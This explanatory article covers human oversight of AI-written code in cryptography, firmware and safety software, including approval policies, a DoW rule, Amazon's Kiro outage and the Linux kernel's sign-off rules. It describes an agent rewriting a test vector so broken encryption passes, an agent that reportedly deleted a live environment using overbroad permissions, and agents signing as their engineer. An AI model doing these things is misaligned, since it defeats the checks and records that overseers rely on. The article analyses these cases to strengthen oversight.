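# Human oversight of AI-written code in cryptography, firmware and safety-critical systems

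## How AI-written code reaches critical software

Human oversight of AI-written code is the set of decisions, records and checks that keep people answerable for software an AI model has written or changed. The model usually works as a *coding agent*, which can read files, edit code and run commands to complete a task. A person describes the task, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours before returning a finished change.

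*Critical code* is code whose failure can break security or cause physical harm. Examples are the library that encrypts a phone's messages, the program that starts a router and the software that controls a car's brakes. The term also covers the build settings and data that control such code. A compiler option can remove a protection that appears in the source code, and a wrong number in a table of dose limits can hurt a patient even if the program is correct.

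Critical code reaches users in much the same way as other code, and AI can now do some of the work at almost every step.

### From request to release

Suppose a maintainer wants to retire an outdated random-number function from a library that signs messages. (A digital signature is a short piece of data that shows which key holder sent a message.) The *request* to the agent may be one sentence asking it to replace the old function everywhere with the operating system's newer one. The maintainer knows that these random numbers must never repeat and that some customers run the library on very small devices, but the request mentions neither fact. The agent has that information only if somebody wrote it down where the agent looks.

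The agent searches the files, edits them and checks that the result still builds. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes this process on the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In that account, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent, in a fresh session, then reads the *diff*, the list of lines added and removed.

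A *commit* records one change to the code in the project's history. Its message can include labelled lines called trailers, such as Signed-off-by, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and Assisted-by, which declares AI help. A *pull request* proposes merging one or more commits into the shared copy of the code.

Opening the pull request sets off the *automated tests*, which a server runs on every proposed change. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. On the Claude Code team a failure here blocks the merge. But a test needs something to tell a right result from a wrong one, and that is its *test oracle*: whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is correct. A test for the signing library might read:

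```
message = b"pay Alice 10"
signature = sign(private_key, message)
assert verify(public_key, message, signature)
```

The third line holds the oracle: the test passes if the library's own `verify` function accepts the signature. This check is sensible but narrow, since it tries one message and depends entirely on `verify` being correct. If the agent edited `sign` and `verify` together and built the same misunderstanding into both, the test will still pass. The agent may also have rewritten the test. An oracle doesn't have to be code. Wang mentions giving Claude a screenshot to compare against the design.

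The next step is *review*, in which a person or program reads the change and looks for faults. On the Claude Code team, agents do most of this reading. Several look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding, while a separate review checks for security faults. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

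Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the review tool to customers, reported that 54% of the company's pull requests now got substantive review comments, up from 16%. That figure counts comments, which can be wrong. *The 80% Threshold*, a blog post by Vaughan (2026), gives a figure for actual faults from a report Anthropic published in June 2026. In a retrospective analysis, automated review caught about a third of past production bugs. Those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third is a real gain, but the review still missed about two thirds. Anthropic warns customers that its tools may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

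*Approval* is the decision to let a change in. *Human approval* is a named person's recorded decision that a change may be merged or released. The Claude Code team bases the number of people required on risk. A classifier model sorts changes into risk tiers that require no person, one or two, and some parts of the code always require a person. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, documentation changes need no human approval if the automated reviews pass, while a change to the program's automatic updater needs one person.

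*Release* delivers the merged code to users. Just before the merge, a queue reruns the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied, because two changes that each pass alone can fail together. New behaviour is usually controlled by a flag, which turns a feature on or off without a new version of the program. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the faster of two release channels, then everyone else. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and undo the change if they find any. Wang acknowledges that every layer misses some problems, so the design relies heavily on fast rollback to deal with what gets through.

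### Vouching, examining and accepting the risk

The word "approved" on a merged change can refer to three different human acts. The submitter vouches for the change by putting it forward, claiming the right to do so and agreeing to answer questions about it. The reviewer examines the change and reports the findings, but may have no authority to release anything, even after reading every line. The approver, who need not have read every line, accepts the risk by deciding that the remaining unknowns are tolerable, given the findings and some knowledge of who depends on the software.

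Small teams have long let one person do two of these jobs. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, reviewers also use the same "Approve" button to report that they found no problems and to give permission to merge. When Anthropic introduced its reviewing agents, it said of approval, "that's still a human call". Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that includes Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes where a team's written policy allows it.

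Anthropic's manual *Claude Approvals* warns that a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. A team's policy sets a number of "seats", meaning people who must approve, and the author can fill one. With one seat, the author's vouching also counts as the approval. With no seats, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a review, so a change can be approved without being examined. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. Teams can close all these gaps, and Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode that only shows what the policy would have decided. Still, a green mark on an old pull request is poor evidence that any particular one of the three acts (vouching, review and approval) took place.

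Help Net Security recounts a harmless case from Anthropic. A product manager asked an assistant called Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing a misleading page of documentation. Claude Tag opened a pull request with the correction. The reviewing agents found nothing to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the change merged that evening. The change was clearly examined, but it is less clear who vouched for it, since the product manager had only asked a question. This hardly matters for a page of documentation, but with the signing library it would leave a customer whose key was stolen with nobody to contact.

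The Claude Code team wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, so long as reverts and incidents do not rise. Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with the change and which check is the right one to catch it. This is persuasive as an argument about finding faults, because a server will run every test on every platform every time, which a tired reviewer won't do. It does less to settle who accepts the risk. Finding more faults reduces that risk, but somebody still has to decide whether what remains is acceptable, and an author who wants the change merged is an awkward choice to make that decision.

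Anthropic's training material is more cautious. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends giving every part of the code an owner, making sure the owners are people, keeping their credentials away from agents and cancelling approvals when new commits arrive. Cancelling approvals matters more with agents than it did before, because an agent can push another fix within minutes and the earlier approval would then cover code written after it was given.

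### Why critical code is harder

Cryptographic code can give right answers and still be wrong. Take ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. For each signature the signer picks a fresh secret random number $k$, derives a value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $h$ is a fingerprint of the message, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a fixed public number. Now let the replacement random-number function return the same $k$ for two different messages. Both signatures then contain the same $r$, and anyone who holds the pair can subtract one equation from the other to get $k = (h_1 - h_2)/(s_1 - s_2) \bmod n$, and from that the private key, $d = (s_1 k - h_1)/r \bmod n$. Both signatures are valid. The three-line test above passes on each of them. Rolling back the change afterwards does not help much either, because the key is already out. Timing can betray a secret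 in a similar way, with every output correct, which is why cryptographers write constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values.

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. Its behavior depends on the chip, the wiring and sometimes when it runs. A small device has few sources of randomness in the first seconds after power-on, so a function whose output never repeats on the maintainer's laptop might produce repeated output in a door lock. The test server will probably miss this because its hardware is different. Firmware is also hard to recall. The Claude Code team can switch off a flag, but a lock that no longer starts cannot download a fix, so somebody has to go to it with a cable or a replacement.

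For safety-critical code, whose failure can injure people, the manufacturer must provide evidence as well as a working program. The evidence must show which requirement each piece of code serves, which tests exercised it, who reviewed the results and what hazards the engineers considered. If the signing library were used in an insulin pump, it would check that dose commands come from the right controller. Even if the new random-number function were flawless, the manufacturer would have to trace the change through those records before releasing it. An agent can draft the records as quickly as the code, but that speed is useful only if someone has grounds to believe the records. Some safety standards therefore require tool qualification, which is evidence that engineers can rely on a development tool without checking all of its output.

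### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic and Google both publish self-reported figures for how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's newest figure, from the filing for its stock-market listing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code base in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company's June report, which Vaughan relays, put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May.

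Those two points may not show a trend. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also didn't disclose how much of the code reaches production without human edits, and it acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

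The growth in volume probably matters more for oversight than the percentage. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September as the 2024 average. Wang reports that the number of changes merged each day into the company's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, an assumed figure that is low for critical code, 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in total at the end of September.

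In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since dropped the measure. He called the number "meaningless" because, he said, AI now deeply influences every part of the code the company touches, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He prefers to cite results, saying that in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI system for coding, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* points out that these numbers do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last.

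The two laboratories are not typical. EconoTimes also cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The survey covers an earlier period and uses a looser definition, so its result is not directly comparable with either company's figure.

Anthropic has a quality figure much like Google's. On the Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number of pull requests exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted about a fifth more changes in total than before. The share can also fall because agents produce many small, safe changes. More seriously for critical code, a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, and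 if a signing function repeats its random number, nobody has a reason to look until a key is stolen. Neither company's figures separate critical code from the rest, so they don't show how much of the world's cryptography, firmware or safety software AI has written.

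## Deciding which changes need human approval and who may give it

An organisation that wants people to approve its critical changes must pick those changes out of its agents' output before they are merged, and decide whose approval counts. The US military's new rule clearly requires a human but is vague on both points.

### The Department of War's rule

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is Instruction 8430.01 from the chief information officer of the US Department of War (DoW). It took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers nearly all software that the department develops, buys or operates, including firmware. Research and prototype work is exempt until it moves into acquisition or use. Paragraph 3.6 deals with AI in software development.

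Under this paragraph, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". Programmers treat outside data, such as text typed into a web form, in a similar way: the program must not rely on it until it has passed a check. For code, this most naturally means that neither the quality of the model nor the agent's own report that everything works counts as verification.

The department's branches and agencies, which it calls Components, must each set up a risk-based review. At a minimum, the review must require a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality. Developers stay fully accountable for the code, and using AI does not relieve them or the government of responsibility for the result.

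Another clause applies to all AI-generated code, critical or not, and explicitly includes scripts and automated tests. This code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Before it enters the code base, it must be checked for vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licence problems. The clause does not require a human to do this, so Components can apparently automate much of it outside the critical parts. They must also record which models and versions they used.

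A Component writing its own policy will find gaps in the Instruction. The glossary defines neither "security-critical" nor "safety-critical". The department's separate policy on mission-critical functions and critical components could supply a starting list, but the Instruction cites it only elsewhere, not in paragraph 3.6. The boundary of "AI-generated" is also unclear. Developers are accountable for code "generated or modified using AI", while the approval duty mentions only AI-generated changes. If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, a Component could defensibly classify the result as AI-generated or not.

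The biggest gap concerns who may approve a change. Paragraph 3.6 doesn't require the approver to hold any qualification or to be independent of the author, and it sets no minimum number of approvers. Nothing in the paragraph stops the developer who prompted the agent from reviewing the result and approving it alone. A later paragraph requires software staff to hold the "Foundational" and "Residential" qualifications from the department's general cyber workforce rules, where applicable. But those rules qualify people for a type of job, so an engineer can be a fully qualified software developer without ever having seen the cipher code in question. Components can also apply for an exception to the whole Instruction.

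This looseness can reasonably be defended, because the same Instruction covers business systems and weapons software, and one definition of "critical" would fit at least one of them badly. But it also means that the protection is only as good as the list each Component draws up.

### Selecting by path, function or consequence

Teams can define which changes need human approval in broadly three ways. A *path rule* selects changes by where the edited files are, for example everything in the folder `crypto/`. A *function rule* selects changes that alter a listed function of the software, such as encrypting messages or checking updates, wherever its code is. A *consequence rule* selects changes by what would happen if they were wrong: who would suffer, whether anyone would notice and whether anyone could undo the damage.

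Suppose a company makes an electronic door lock and requires human approval for every change in `crypto/` and `boot/`. In one week its coding agent proposes five changes.

The agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the cipher file `crypto/aes.c`. The compiler ignores comments, so the lock's behavior will not change.

In `config/defaults.yaml`, the agent changes the default cipher from `aes-256-gcm` to `aes-256-cbc` because an older phone app supports only the latter. Both use the same key length, but CBC, unlike GCM, does not detect tampering on its own. With the new default, somebody can alter an encrypted message on its way to the lock, and the lock may accept it.

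An agent can make a failing encryption test pass by altering its test vector, which is an input paired with its known correct output, often copied from a published standard. For example, an earlier edit introduces an error into the encryption code and the test fails. The agent then replaces the expected output in `tests/vectors/gcm.json` with the faulty code's output.

**A compiler flag.** The program has grown too big for the lock's memory, so the agent shrinks it by deleting `-fstack-protector-strong` from `build/Makefile`. That flag tells the compiler to add checks that stop the program when oversized input has overwritten nearby memory, a common first step in taking over a device.

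**A bootloader version check.** The bootloader is the small program that runs first and decides whether to accept new firmware. It refuses old versions, so that an attacker can't reinstall one with a known flaw. A customer wants failed updates to fall back to the previous release, so the agent edits `boot/version.c`:

```
if (new_version < installed_version) reject();       /* before */
if (new_version + 1 < installed_version) reject();   /* after  */
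```

The lock now accepts firmware one version older than its own. If it then records the older version as the installed one, an attacker can keep downgrading it, one version at a time, through every earlier release.

| Change | Path rule (`crypto/`, `boot/`) | Function rule | Consequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in cipher file | Flags it needlessly | Lets it through | Lets it through |
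| Default cipher | Misses it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Test vector | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it, if weakened tests count as harm |
| Compiler flag | Misses it | Misses it, unless the list includes build settings | Flags it, if the assessor knows what the flag does |
| Bootloader version check | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |

The path rule sends an approver one harmless change and one dangerous one, and it misses three other dangerous ones. The company can catch all five by adding `config/`, `tests/vectors/` and `build/` to its list, but an approver then also sees every new menu language and every renamed build target. Even with the longer list, the rule would miss the most dangerous change of the week if somebody moved the version comparison into a shared folder called `util/`.

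The function rule fails on the compiler flag because the flag affects every function in the program without being part of any one of them. It fails on the test vector because altering the vector doesn't change the program that customers receive. DoW's phrase "security- or safety-critical functionality" has the same weakness. DoW's code-review clause covers automated tests, so a Component would have to review the altered vector, but it isn't clear that a human would have to approve it.

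The consequence rule works best in this example, but whoever applies it has to know the consequences. An engineer or model without knowledge of stack protection will treat the change as just a way to save memory. And if a model does the rating, an AI is deciding whether a human reviews AI output. A path rule has the great advantage that a server can apply it the same way every time, however persuasively the change is described.

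It seems best to combine the path list with a judgement about consequences. Changes in the listed folders need human approval, as changes to certain parts of the code do on Anthropic's Claude Code team. A judgement about consequences can extend that requirement to other changes, but only a mechanical proof should exempt a change from it. For the comment, the server could build the firmware before and after the edit and compare the two files byte by byte. If they match, the edit cannot affect the lock. They may differ even when only a comment was added, because some programs embed line numbers and a new line shifts those. The altered test vector would also pass the comparison, so the exemption must apply only if the change leaves tests and build settings alone.

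### A proposal for graduated oversight

A consequence rule need not depend on somebody's mood that day. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposed in June a fixed procedure for banks and other regulated firms. It rates each task on four scales before the agent starts:

- regulatory impact: whether the code affects a "strategic" function, one for which a regulator requires human oversight, such as approving loans;
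- customer proximity: direct, indirect or internal;
- reversibility: whether the firm can roll the change back without harming customers;
- data sensitivity: whether the agent works with personal, business or public data.

The ratings lead to one of three tiers. In Tier 1 the agent stops before writing anything, a person approves the approach, and a person later authorises deployment as well. In Tier 2 the agent writes and tests the code on its own and a person approves deployment. In Tier 3 the whole process is automatic, with monitoring afterwards. The procedure runs through its checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

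1. If the task affects a strategic function, it goes to Tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to Tier 2.
3. If it affects them indirectly and involves personal data or cannot be reversed, it goes to Tier 2.
4. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, it goes to Tier 1.
5. If the code has a direct dependency link to a strategic function, it goes to Tier 1; if the link is longer, Tier 2.
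6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

Kang claims that this procedure is *monotonic*, meaning that a higher risk rating never leads to less oversight, but the order of the checks makes this false. The customer checks don't catch an internal tool with a direct link to the loan-approval code, so it reaches the dependency check, which puts it in Tier 1. If customers could use the same tool directly, the customer check would apply first and put it in Tier 2, so the riskier tool would get less oversight. Low confidence produces the same result. An internal task with doubtful ratings goes to Tier 1, while a customer-facing task with equally doubtful ratings goes to Tier 2, even if the doubt is about whether it touches loan approval. Moving every check that leads to Tier 1 to the front would fix both problems.

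The compiler flag is a problem here too, because it looks as internal as the new build pipeline for a test environment that Kang's worked examples put in Tier 3. It will reach a person only if the firm's dependency map shows that build settings affect the code they compile. Kang acknowledges more generally that confident but wrong ratings can send a task to the wrong tier.

Firms may also move a type of task down a tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the consent of the compliance department. Twenty deployments are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If each were an independent trial, 20 successes in a row would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or almost 14%. A clean record is even weaker evidence for cryptographic code, because its faults can go unnoticed.

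The evaluation of the proposal is entirely on paper. Kang matched it against the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk and found a counterpart for all 17 of the requirements that applied, though neither the bank nor any regulated firm has checked this reading. A review by five to eight practitioners is still pending. The headline result is that graduated oversight preserves 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a central estimate of about 91%. That central figure is a weighted average:

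$$0.70 \times 98\% + 0.20 \times 85\% + 0.10 \times 55\% = 91.1\%$$

The first number in each product is the assumed share of tasks in Tiers 3, 2 and 1, and the second is the assumed speed in that tier. Kang says all six numbers are estimates. The result depends heavily on most work being harmless. A team that maintains a bootloader might have 60% of its tasks in Tier 1, 30% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3, and with the same assumed speeds it would keep only about 68%. More importantly, the model estimates only speed. Nobody has yet measured how often the procedure puts a dangerous change in the wrong tier, or whether the approvals it requires catch faults.

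### Amazon and the disputed sign-off rule

Press reports in 2026 said Amazon had tightened approval after AI-related failures. Amazon disputes most of this, including the rule reported in the headlines.

The first episode took place in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it pushes a change. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which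 were wider than expected.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and drew no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event entirely false. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, so this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon did add safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack noted that AWS had not specified who counts as a "peer".

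These accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about how the failure happened. In both, a person's permissions were too broad. If the employees are also right about what Kiro did, those permissions let the agent bypass an existing two-person rule. A company with an excellent approval policy can still lose a system this way unless the agent's credentials make unapproved changes impossible.

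In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, which the company attributed to an erroneous software deployment. The *Financial Times* then reported on a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. According to the text reposted by SoylentNews, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many other things, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the later one. The *Financial Times* article also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had introduced a new rule under which junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" a more senior colleague's sign-off on any AI-assisted change.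 Another copy of the article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, lacks the words "will now", and without them the sentence could describe an existing practice. It is unclear which wording came later.

Amazon rejected both the diagnosis and the rule. It said that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems rather than AI for this incident, because they let a user's error spread further than it should have. It called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions. It also told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level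 engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It described the meeting as a regular weekly one. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates the company's two public rebuttals to about 20 February and 11 March, and reads them as a sign that the company is coping rather than informing.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* is too confident in presenting the rule as fact and leaving out Amazon's denial. The *Financial Times* had internal documents, but Amazon has flatly denied the rule, so it should not serve as an example of what large companies do.

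Another reported measure is easier to reconcile with Amazon's position. In documents obtained by CNBC and cited by Roytburg, Treadwell introduces "controlled friction" into deployments that involve the most critical parts of the retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes temporary practices for about 335 "Tier-1" systems that can directly affect customers. If the friction applied to every change in those systems, whether or not AI was involved, Amazon could have introduced it without a new requirement specifically for engineers who use AI. That would be a coarse form of selection by consequence, because it sorts whole systems rather than individual changes.

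Rules that depend on who wrote the code can also miss cases like the wiki incident. Amazon says an engineer made the error after reading bad advice from an AI tool. If the engineer also typed the change, it was not AI-generated, so DoW's approval duty would not cover it. A rule based on consequences would treat it like any other change to the shopping site. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) reported in November that Amazon had since revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

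### Seniority, knowledge and independence

The senior sign-off rule is worth testing even as a rumour, because it is an obvious step for a worried company to take. The public accounts of the Amazon case contain no figures on what senior approvers catch, so the test has to rely on the incidents themselves.

In the wiki incident, the most useful approver would have been somebody who knew that the page was out of date. An engineer who had worked on that system the week before would probably have known, whatever their grade, while a very senior engineer from another department might have looked up the same page and agreed with it. If The Verge's account is right, the Kiro incident lacked a second person between the agent and the live system. A colleague of the same rank who asked why the agent needed permission to delete anything would have been enough.

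The door lock changes also call for approvers with particular knowledge. To catch the altered test vector, an approver has to know that the numbers come from a published standard and compare them with it, which a careful junior engineer can do in minutes. The default cipher needs someone who knows which phone apps connect to the lock, and whoever maintains the update code is the best person to review the version check. The case for a senior approver is strongest for the compiler flag, since engineers tend to learn what such flags are for by watching a product fail without them. Even so, seniority is only a rough proxy for knowing about compilers.

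Seniority makes it easier to refuse a change. A junior engineer may see that the test vector is wrong and still give way to an impatient author who outranks them. Someone with authority over the release can hold it back and knows who will be angry about the delay, which matters when deciding whether to accept a risk. This is not a reason to have senior people read every AI-assisted change, because there are few of them and each would have little time per change.

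The reported rule would also have left a gap by covering only changes by junior and mid-level engineers. A senior engineer could have merged an agent's work with no additional signature. Senior engineers have blind spots about their own projects too, and colleagues are less likely to question them.

When an agent writes the code, the person who gave it the task is in much the same position as an author. They chose the goal, they want it finished, and they may have spent an hour reading the agent's explanations of why its approach is right. If the task was mistaken, as with the customer who wanted older firmware back, they are badly placed to notice. Kang's proposal forbids the agent that generates code from approving its own deployment. That is sensible, but the person who set the task can still approve the result. Anthropic's product for automated approval similarly lets an author count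 as one of the required approvers. Using a second copy of the same model as the checker adds some independence, but both copies may share a misunderstanding.

Aviation, automotive and medical standards have formal rules about independence. For critical code elsewhere, a reasonable minimum would be that the approver can explain how the component fails, did not write the change or prompt the agent, and has the power to stop the release. The approver needs no particular job title, although the power to stop a release often comes with one. Two people can meet these requirements together. For the version check, the maintainer of the update code could examine the change and the head of product security could accept the remaining risk. A project with a single maintainer cannot meet this minimum on its own, and should find an outside reviewer for the few changes that could do lasting damage.

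The decision should also leave a record that someone can check later. In Tier 1, Kang asks for the approver's identity, the times of the review, the reasons for the decision and a cryptographic signature on the authorisation to deploy. The reasons are the most valuable part, because a signature alone doesn't show whether the approver spent an hour on the change or four seconds.

### Legal responsibility in the European Union

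European law places the main responsibility on the manufacturer, regardless of who inside the company approves a change. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network, although cars, aircraft and medical devices largely fall under their own rules. The company that sells a product under its own name must assess the product's security risks, meet the Act's security requirements, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and exercise due diligence over third-party components. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

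The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier ones. Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their software into its door lock is liable for the lock.

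Neither law exempts AI-written code, and neither shifts the manufacturer's responsibility to the employee who approved it. The Directive gives companies a reason to keep good approval records. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

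## Recording which parts an AI system wrote

An approval record is more useful if it also shows which tools produced the change. If an AI company discovered that one version of its model often ignored error codes, anyone who had used that version on critical code would want to find every change it wrote. Open-source projects have tried to keep this information in their commits. Their rules affect many companies that don't contribute code, because phones, cars and door locks run on code from projects such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library).

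### Why only a person can sign off

Linux developers vouch for the origin of their code under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that the project introduced in 2004, after the software company SCO had sued IBM over code in Linux. A developer accepts it by adding a Signed-off-by line with a name and an email address. The line certifies that at least one of these is true:

- the developer wrote the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
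- the code builds on earlier work whose licence allows this use;
- another person who certified the same thing passed the code on, and the developer has not changed it.

The developer also accepts that the contribution and the sign-off will stay public indefinitely. Each person who forwards a patch (a proposed change, usually sent by email) adds another sign-off line, so the lines show its route into the kernel.

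AI-written code fits these clauses awkwardly. If an engineer typed one sentence and an agent wrote everything else, it is hard to argue that the engineer wrote the code "in part", as the first clause requires. The second clause requires knowing which earlier work the code builds on, and a model's output doesn't come with a list of the programs the model learned from. The third requires another person to have certified the code, and an agent isn't a person.

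The Linux kernel's guide *AI Coding Assistants* leaves that judgement to the human submitter. It forbids AI agents to add Signed-off-by tags because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility. The duty to review goes beyond the DCO, which covers the code's origin but not whether it works. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* describes the DCO's role as keeping a human accountable for every patch. An agent can't be sued, and it won't be available to answer questions about the code two years later.

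Nothing technical enforces the ban. A Signed-off-by line is plain text, and the command `git commit -s` fills in whatever name is in the computer's settings, so an agent on an engineer's laptop can sign as the engineer. Under the kernel's procedure for fixing bugs with AI, which tries to prevent this, the agent commits its fix without a sign-off and must never send anything itself, and a person then reviews the result. But a maintainer who receives the patch can't tell from the signature whether the procedure was followed.

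### The kernel's short-lived Assisted-by rule

The guide once required a second line, Assisted-by, to declare the AI's help. Torvalds, who created and still leads Linux, merged the document on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. It shipped with Linux 7.0. Copies from later in the year differ so much that any quotation of the rule needs a date.

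| Copy of the guide | Line required for AI help |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]` |
| 7 September 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]` |
| 5 November 2026 | None |

The Linux kernel guide for version 7.0 gave the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. Coccinelle and sparse are programs that analyse C code. Contributors did not have to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

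The model's name was the first detail the Linux kernel guide dropped from its AI attribution format. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued on 1 July that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising while adding little or no useful information. He proposed writing just "LLM", for large language model. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, argued for making the version optional because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public (quoted in Chehab (2026), *Re: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*). By September the guide had adopted "LLM".

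Kernel developers removed the rest of the rule a month later. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 kernel developers, agreed on 8 October to drop the tag. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, posted the patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal on 16 October, but the copy of the rules from 5 November no longer has the section. The rule about Signed-off-by has not changed.

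The maintainers gave up on the tag mainly because most people ignored it. In July, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total (*Re: simplify attribution*, 2026). He wanted the project to enforce the rule or drop it. Linux Stans reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the 7.3 cycle carried the tag, about 10%. The share had roughly doubled by the time the maintainers gave up, but it was still very low.

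Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had argued in July for getting people to follow the rule. He didn't care which model they named. Koolstra (2026), in *Re: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes him as wanting only the "signal" that somebody was using one. The project did little to enforce the rule. A March patch, *[PATCH] docs*, included a warning that leaving out the tag might impede a contribution's acceptance. Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, wrote a check for the kernel's patch-checking script, but it tested only the tag's format. It would have accepted `Assisted-by: banana:7` and given no warning about a patch with no tag.

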